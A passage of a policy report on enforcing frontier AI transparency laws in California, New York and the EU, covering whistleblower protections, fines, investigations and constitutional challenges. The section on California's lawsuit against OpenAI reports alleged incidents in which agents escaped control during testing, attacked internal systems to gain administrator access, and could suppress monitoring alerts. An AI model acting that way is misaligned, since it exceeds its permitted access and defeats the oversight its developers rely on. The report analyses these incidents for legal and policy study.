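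A court can order the company to keep a covered employee on while her case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would make other covered employees afraid to speak, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

It is less clear how much money an employee could recover. Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI thinks existing remedies in the Labor Code apply, but the civil penalty there is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large frontier developer.

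Employees may worry more about losing shares than losing wages. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, is equity. Courts disagree about whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover unvested shares, and SB 53 doesn't settle the question.

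### What California's general law adds

Most people at an AI company are probably not covered employees, but California has protected whistleblowers in every industry for decades. The main provision, Labor Code section 1102.5 (reproduced by FindLaw), protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they report shows a violation of state or federal law. The employee can report to any government or law enforcement agency, a boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The section also protects people who refuse to take part in a violation and forbids retaliation against an employee because a family member reported one.

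SB 53 expressly preserves these rights, including for employees it doesn't cover. A salesperson who learns that the company published a false safety claim can therefore report it to the Attorney General. The general law may also protect the security engineer who reports the stolen weights, because theft is a crime whoever commits it. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeals court applied section 1102.5 to a dental worker who lost her job after telling the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring.

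An exception for trade secrets weakens the general law. It lets employers act against employees who violate their confidentiality, and a company could claim that unpublished test results are trade secrets. SB 53's protection for covered employees has no such exception. Federal law gives anyone immunity from a trade-secret lawsuit for confidentially reporting a suspected violation to the government, but that immunity doesn't protect an employee from being fired.

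### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators limited the new protections to covered employees. The working group whose report shaped the bill had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the change, but Wiener's office declined to answer.

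The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing concerning. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended it as a compromise. Gandhi said that companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations, and that a very broad law would let more people misuse the protections.

A better defence is that section 1102.5 already protects everyone else. However, it doesn't cover employees who report dangers that break no law, which is the problem raised in the Right to Warn letter. Releasing a very dangerous model can be legal under SB 53. A product engineer who thinks the release could cause a pandemic has no statutory protection in California for telling the Attorney General, unless the engineer's job includes managing such risks or the company has also broken a law.

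Gandhi's worry about misuse also seems weaker when the law protects only reports to officials and people inside the company. An employee with a grudge can't embarrass a company very much by calling a confidential hotline. The worry would be stronger if the law protected leaks to the press.

### The Attorney General's yearly report

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures. Like the Cal OES report on incidents, it must be anonymised and aggregated, and it must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. The disclosures themselves are exempt from public-records requests.

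The report will include only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will leave out most of those that employees make to federal agencies or through companies' internal channels. It may also leave out reports from ordinary employees under section 1102.5. Small totals will be as hard to interpret as the incident counts, since zero could mean that nothing went wrong or that employees were afraid to speak. The Legislature could make the figures more useful by requiring each large developer to publish how many reports its internal channel received and how many led to a change.

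The Attorney General may also pass an individual disclosure to other parts of government, on the same terms as an incident report. Those terms protect trade secrets but don't explicitly protect the employee's identity, which could deter someone already nervous about calling.

### New York's labour law

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower article. The version that the New York State Senate published preserves rights under other laws, and the most important of these is section 740 of New York's Labor Law. Employers must post the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* at work.

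Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in most ways. It protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, whatever their job. They need only reasonably believe that the employer is breaking a law or that its activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no threshold of fifty deaths. They can also take a concern to any member of Congress or a state legislature, which would be risky under SB 53.

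To be protected in New York, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. This isn't required in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence. An employee who wins in court can get reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted wilfully, punitive damages. An employee who sues without any basis may have to pay the employer's legal fees. The state doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

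New York's law doesn't protect disclosures to the press either. It also probably won't help someone who works only in San Francisco, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters.

### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. This protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who reported such breaches before then had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their names secret.

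The Directive covers far more people than either US law does. It applies to employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, but a reasonable suspicion is enough, and a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it.

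People can report internally, to a national authority or to an EU body such as the AI Office, in any order. The AI Office opened a dedicated channel on 24 November 2025. AIWI (2025), a nonprofit for AI whistleblowers that gave some advice on the channel's policies, called it the first of its kind in the world. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from anyone with a professional connection to a provider, and lets officials ask follow-up questions through an inbox without learning who the person is. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

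Unlike the American laws, the Directive sometimes protects people who go public. Article 15, *Public Disclosures*, protects them if they have already reported to the authorities and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that going to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence. These conditions are close to the ones ARTICLE 19 recommends, and they give the authorities a good reason to answer on time.

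The main limit is geographical. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but a French court can't easily give that researcher their job back. SB 53 doesn't list the European Commission among its protected recipients, so anonymity would be the researcher's best defence.

### The federal bill

Six senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the country who report violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger that the company had failed to address properly. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and companies couldn't use non-disclosure agreements to take these rights away.

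Twenty-two groups support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

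Even if the bill passed, it would do little to enforce the state transparency laws. As Gitau and colleagues point out, it doesn't protect reports that a company has violated state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would be protected only if they also showed a breach of federal law or a substantial danger. They recommend adding protection for public disclosure under conditions much like Europe's.

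### A contractor and a missing test

Suppose Elena is a self-employed contractor who tests a large developer's models. In February 2027 she finds that the safeguards on a new model let through 30 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous virus. The developer releases the model in March. Its published risk summary describes another test, in which the safeguards blocked 99 of 100 requests, and doesn't mention hers.

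If Elena works in California, the first question is whether she is an employee. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775* presumes that she is. To prove otherwise, the developer must generally show that it doesn't control her work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business of the same kind. It would struggle to show the second, because testing models is a normal part of developing them. But she can't be sure she is covered, because the Labor Code exempts some professionals and business-to-business contracts from this test.

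If Elena is an employee, she is almost certainly covered, since she was assessing the risk of an incident. She also has a good case that the developer violated SB 53, which requires it to summarise the results of its risk assessments and forbids misleading statements about them. The developer might reply that her test was experimental and not part of its framework. She would still be protected if she reasonably believed that it had violated the law, and she could go straight to the Attorney General. But if a court later decided that she was a genuine contractor, she would have lost her contract and would have no claim under SB 53.

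In New York, section 740 would cover Elena whether or not she counted as an employee, provided she didn't employ anyone herself. She would normally have to raise the omission with a supervisor first. If she reasonably believed the supervisor already knew and wouldn't correct it, she could go directly to the attorney general or the new office that administers the RAISE Act.

If Elena works in Paris, her status isn't a problem, but the breach is harder to identify. The developer published its summary under the voluntary Code of Practice, so leaving out a test may not break EU law. But she could reasonably suspect that the developer also left the test out of its confidential report to the AI Office. That would be much more serious, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office has that report and could check. If she reported her suspicion through the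 AI Office's tool on 1 March and it had taken no appropriate action by the deadline for its response, normally about three months later, she could take her story to a newspaper and keep her protection. She might not have to wait if customers could immediately use the flaw to get dangerous help.

Her protection also depends on who pays her. The table shows whether each set of rules would protect her from retaliation by the developer.

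| Elena's position | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, working directly for the developer | Only if she legally counts as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied by a staffing agency | Probably, for reporting a violation, because section 1102.5 also binds many companies that use agency workers | Probably, if the developer directs her work | Yes |
| Employed by an outside testing organisation | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

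The last row matters more as companies give outside evaluators internal access. The six METR staff who received employee-like access at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so California's whistleblower laws would probably not help them if Anthropic ended their access after a critical report. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill has the same gap. For now, these evaluators' freedom to speak depends on the terms METR negotiated.

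## Penalties, investigations and legal challenges

Only California's Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53, for example after an employee reports a hidden test. The Attorney General must sue, and a court can then impose up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. From 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can fine a company without going to court, and the maximum fine rises with the company's size.

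### How much a violation can cost

Under both US penalty clauses, a court can fine a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. New York's statute sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, although a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, describes the fines as "starting at $1 million". The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and she negotiated the lower amounts.

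For intentional or negligent breaches, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. The table applies each maximum to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, on the assumption that the whole group's turnover counts.

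| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the fine | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Maximum for one violation by Alphabet | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | About $12 billion |
| Time Alphabet takes to earn that much | 79 seconds | 79 seconds, then 4 minutes | 11 days |

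A fine gives a company a financial reason to comply only if the expected fine exceeds the cost of compliance. For example, a developer with $10 billion in revenue might lose $50 million in sales by delaying a release for one more week of testing that its framework requires. If it had a 20 percent chance of being caught skipping the test, California's maximum fine under SB 53 would have an expected cost of $200,000, or $1 million if detection were certain. The European maximum would be $300 million, with an expected cost of $60 million, so the delay would be cheaper. SB 53's fine alone would therefore give this company no financial reason to wait, though a scandal could also be costly. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum.

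One episode can involve several violations. A company that broke its framework, published a report that hid the breach and then publicly claimed to have complied might have committed three violations, with a maximum total fine of $3 million. In February, Fortune reported that The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

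The 1986 right-to-know law for chemicals treats each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation, but neither US AI statute does. The chemicals law originally set a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day for a missing pollution report, and inflation adjustments have raised it to about $70,000. A factory that files its report fifteen days late therefore faces a higher maximum penalty than an AI developer that makes one false statement about the risk of a pandemic.

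### Smaller developers

Both penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so neither allows a fine against a start-up with $300 million in revenue that ignores its lighter duties or misleads people about catastrophic risk.

Older laws may fill part of the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law treats a business practice that breaks almost any other law as unfair competition. The Attorney General, county district attorneys and the attorneys of the largest cities can use it to seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 reserves its own civil penalty for the Attorney General, so a company might argue that nobody else may enforce the Act this way. Section 5 of the Act, which preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", would count against that argument. New York's attorney general has a similar general power to seek court orders against businesses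 that repeatedly break the law.

Under these older laws, a small developer risks far larger penalties for lying to its customers than for hiding an accident from the state, because they are counted per violation. The start-up's failure to report a critical safety incident might count as one violation, at $2,500. A false safety claim sent to 100,000 Californian customers might count as 100,000 violations, with a theoretical maximum of $250 million.

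### Fines for broken promises

SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises enforceable even if nobody relied on them or was harmed. This is one of the law's better ideas, but it burdens some companies more than others.

One developer might promise not to release any model that correctly answers more than 5 percent of a set of dangerous virology questions, while another promises to release models only when it judges the risk acceptable. If both release a model that scores 7 percent, only the first has violated the law, even though the public is in the same danger from each and the first gave people far more useful information.

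Under American privacy law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can punish a company for breaking its published privacy policy, and for decades corporate lawyers have written policies that are difficult to break. The same lawyers will advise AI developers on their safety rules. A $1 million fine may be too small to change much on its own, but a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass it and could help others sue.

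Companies also have reasons to make specific commitments. Business customers want to know what they are buying, researchers prefer to work for companies with serious commitments, and New York's Act requires a framework that describes the company's practices "in detail". A legislature could also weaken the incentive to be vague by reducing the penalty when a company promptly discloses that it missed a specific target, and by treating a framework with no measurable threshold as non-compliant.

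New York could probably do some of this without new legislation. Its office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, while Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave the agency overseeing SB 53 no similarly broad power. The New York State Senate's text specifically allows the office to consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks and provide more information after an incident. Large developers will pay for the office through a yearly charge, so its budget should depend less on the state's finances.

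### How officials get the evidence

SB 53 creates no inspectors and gives the Attorney General no new power to examine a model or demand test results. The office can instead use its general powers. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and the Attorney General's investigative subpoenas are normally based on this authority. If a company refuses, the office has to ask a court to order compliance.

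The Attorney General also needs staff who understand the answers. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". They will negotiate over technical records with companies that can afford many more such specialists.

The final Act gives New York's new office no express power to inspect AI developers and leaves most penalties to the attorney general. One of the first things companies contest may be whether the office can demand internal records through its rules. However, the National Law Review predicted in January 2026 that the office would question developers as closely as its parent department, which has a reputation for toughness, examines banks' cybersecurity.

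The Commission has much stronger tools. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can:

- require a provider to hand over documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code
- require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk
- restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal or recall

The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. A provider that refuses access, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, 3 percent of global annual turnover. In California, a company that delays complying with a subpoena risks a court order to comply.

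### What a member of the public can do

A resident who thinks a published safety report is false can write to the Attorney General, who doesn't have to investigate. New York's Act states that it creates no private right to sue. SB 53 has no such sentence, but only the Attorney General can recover its penalties.

California's Unfair Competition Law may allow a narrow set of private lawsuits. It lets people sue over an unlawful business practice if they lost money or property because of it. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed bank customers to use it to enforce a federal disclosure law, even though Congress had removed the right to sue under that law itself. By the same reasoning, a hospital that bought a subscription because of a false safety claim might be able to sue for a refund and an injunction. Someone who had never paid the company couldn't sue, even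 if they faced the same risk of dying in a pandemic. A test based on lost money suits faulty products better than hazards that also reach people who aren't customers.

Californians have a better chance of making officials carry out their legal duties. Courts in the state can order an agency to perform a clear duty, and they often let members of the public request such an order on matters of general interest. If Cal OES failed to produce its yearly incident report, a newspaper could probably sue. It couldn't use this procedure to force the Attorney General to prosecute, because prosecution is discretionary.

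In the EU, downstream providers, which build AI systems on general-purpose models, have the clearest right to complain. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, they can send the Commission a reasoned complaint that a model's provider has broken the rules. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a risk. Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority under Article 85, but those authorities supervise AI systems, and only the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission does not have to open a case in response to any of these complaints or alerts.

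The AI Act is on the list of EU laws that approved organisations, such as consumer organisations, can enforce through representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many consumers. An organisation might ask a court to stop a provider from selling a model whose systemic risks it hasn't assessed. The provider would probably reply that it owes the duty of assessment to the Commission, and that breaching it didn't harm anyone as a consumer. Courts have not yet settled the question.

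The 1986 chemical law gives the public far more power to enforce it. Any person can sue a factory that fails to file its pollution report, but must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and EPA. The suit can't go ahead if EPA is already pursuing the same violation. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury, but a successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, so a small group with a strong case can afford to sue.

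The Supreme Court weakened this right in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago manufacturer had filed no reports for years, then filed them all after an environmental group gave notice. The Court held that the group couldn't sue over violations that were entirely in the past, because a penalty paid to the Treasury wouldn't repair any injury to the group. Companies can therefore wait to be caught and then comply. But the notice did produce the missing reports that the neighbours needed.

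A citizen suit would work similarly for a missing AI document. A nonprofit could give notice that a developer had released a model without a transparency report, and the developer would have 60 days to publish one. *Steel Co.* limits only the federal courts, so California could also let its own courts impose penalties for past violations.

Companies would reasonably object that private suits invite abuse. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, gives private enforcers a quarter of the penalties. They send thousands of notices a year, and many businesses settle to avoid the cost of a trial. SB 53 could avoid the worst abuses by offering plaintiffs legal fees but no share of the penalty, and by limiting private suits to documents that are missing or omit a required item. The Attorney General would still handle claims that a risk assessment is misleading.

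### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's largest enforcement action over frontier AI so far relies mainly on laws much older than the technology. In September 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. At the end of the month he served an investigative subpoena, which he described as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of incidents involving misaligned activity by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

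Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. But the introduction accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

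The older laws have advantages for the state. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, whether it released the model, or whether an event fits one of SB 53's four definitions of a critical safety incident. The court can order the company to make changes as well as pay. Unfair-competition penalties can grow very large because courts may count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. OpenAI also can't defend itself by showing that it complied with SB 53, because the Act doesn't relieve companies of their duties under other laws.

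The nuisance claim might not succeed, though. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe streets. California courts have applied nuisance law to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. Bonta has to persuade a court that the danger from OpenAI's testing already interferes with public rights, although the best-known incident injured nobody. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson also told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

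Even if every company has the problem, that isn't reassuring, and the public will want to know how often it happens at each one.

The lawsuit has already made part of the answer public for OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also says that OpenAI's own experimental agents attacked the company's internal systems and gained administrator-level access. Bonta says that OpenAI wouldn't give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and had answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has yet tested these allegations. Court filings are generally open to the public, while SB 53's incident reports are permanently exempt from public-records requests. Nothing in SB 53 would have required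 the state or OpenAI to publish the number of times the company lost control of its agents.

The case could also make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta relied on OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and on its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide it is safer to say nothing, which is a strong argument for making such disclosures compulsory. A company would then gain no legal advantage over its competitors by staying silent.

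Investigators may also find it harder to get facts from employees. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research for their review of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. SB 53 wouldn't protect a report to outside evaluators even if it concerned a real danger.

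### Other investigations

Alabama began its inquiry before California announced a formal one. On 24 August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the intrusion, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer law. A state without a frontier AI statute can therefore still demand answers, but its residents won't necessarily see them. Duball also mentions reports of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

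Reuters (December 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation into their agents' intrusions would test whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such incidents, and whether the Commission is willing to use powers it gained only in August.

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the Commission could hardly have completed a case in four months. New York's penalties don't apply until January. Companies therefore have no past penalties to consider when deciding how seriously to take these laws.

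### Whether the state can make companies speak

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may still generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. A law that compels other kinds of speech may have to meet strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling purpose and be no broader than necessary. Few laws survive that test, so the outcome of a challenge to SB 53 would depend largely on which standard the court applied.

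The most obvious precedent for a challenger is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and handled categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

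Like that law, SB 53 makes large companies explain how they define a sensitive concept, assess it and act on it. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as contested as "disinformation", since some experts expect AI to cause a disaster within a few years and others think the idea is science fiction. The developer could then argue that a risk assessment is an opinion, and that the state may not compel a company to publish one.

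The state replies that a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent can be difficult to measure, but is a property of a product, not a political viewpoint. Another Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), helps both sides. The court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, because the rule required companies to judge lawful speech. But the court added that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Most of the dangers SB 53 covers, such as a cyberattack or a loss of control, have little to do with anyone's opinions. Its weapons category is slightly more open to challenge, because a model gives that kind of help in words.

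Later decisions are also mixed. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report information about large price increases to the state. That November it temporarily blocked, during an appeal, a California law that requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. It declined to block a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The financial-risk reports are closer to SB 53's summaries because they contain predictions and judgement, while emissions figures are quantities.

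If that distinction holds, stricter content rules could be easier to defend than the present loose ones. SB 53 lets companies publish little more than opinions, such as "The risk is acceptable." A legislature worried about the First Amendment should therefore ask for more numerical facts from tests, such as "The safeguards blocked 70 of 100 dangerous requests."

Companies can also argue that disclosure laws expose their trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called that law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The argument is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both let developers redact trade secrets.

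The ban on misleading statements looks more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the publication duties, at least for claims that help sell a product, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. The ban is less certain to hold for an executive's essay on the future of AI, which a court might treat as political speech. The good-faith defence should keep most such cases out of court.

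The factual items in a transparency report would probably survive a challenge, and the summaries of risk assessments have a reasonable chance. Preventing mass death is about as compelling a purpose as a state can have, but a court could ask why confidential reports to officials wouldn't achieve it. California would then have to explain what publication adds, which would be easier because the Legislature found that mandatory reporting is needed to inform the public as well as the government. New York's Act would come before a different federal appeals court, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

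### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The order created a litigation task force in the Justice Department and told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

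An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, or by giving an agency the power to make rules that override it. Without such a statute, the federal government has to persuade a court that the state law is unconstitutional. The National Law Review expected the government to argue that New York's Act interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules, or compels speech.

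The commerce argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, which helps the state's case. A company with little connection to California would still have a better argument than one based in San Francisco.

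Congress could settle the matter but has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House again called for preemption in a 2026 policy framework that covered state laws on AI development. Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress in mid-November. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January, and both state laws stand in the meantime.

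Supporters of preemption fairly argue that a developer selling the same model in every state may spend its time on paperwork if it must satisfy fifty legislatures. California applies the same reasoning within the state, where SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But the burden so far is modest, because New York rewrote its Act to match most of SB 53.

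The more serious objection to preemption is that it could remove the state duties without replacing them with comparable ones. The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Duball describes a non-binding framework under which OpenAI and other companies promised more internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the companies still had to make those promises more specific. Neither citizens nor attorneys general can enforce such promises unless a company misleads people about keeping them.

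Congress handled the overlap between state and federal disclosure laws better in 1986, when it passed the federal right-to-know Act for chemicals. Some states, including New Jersey, already had their own laws, and the Act set national duties while expressly leaving state and local laws in place. A federal AI law could do the same by requiring every large developer to publish a framework and a risk summary while letting states ask for more. If Congress instead set a single rule for the whole country, SB 53 would give way automatically, because its terms make it subject to federal preemption, and the public would be entitled only to what the federal law required companies to publish.
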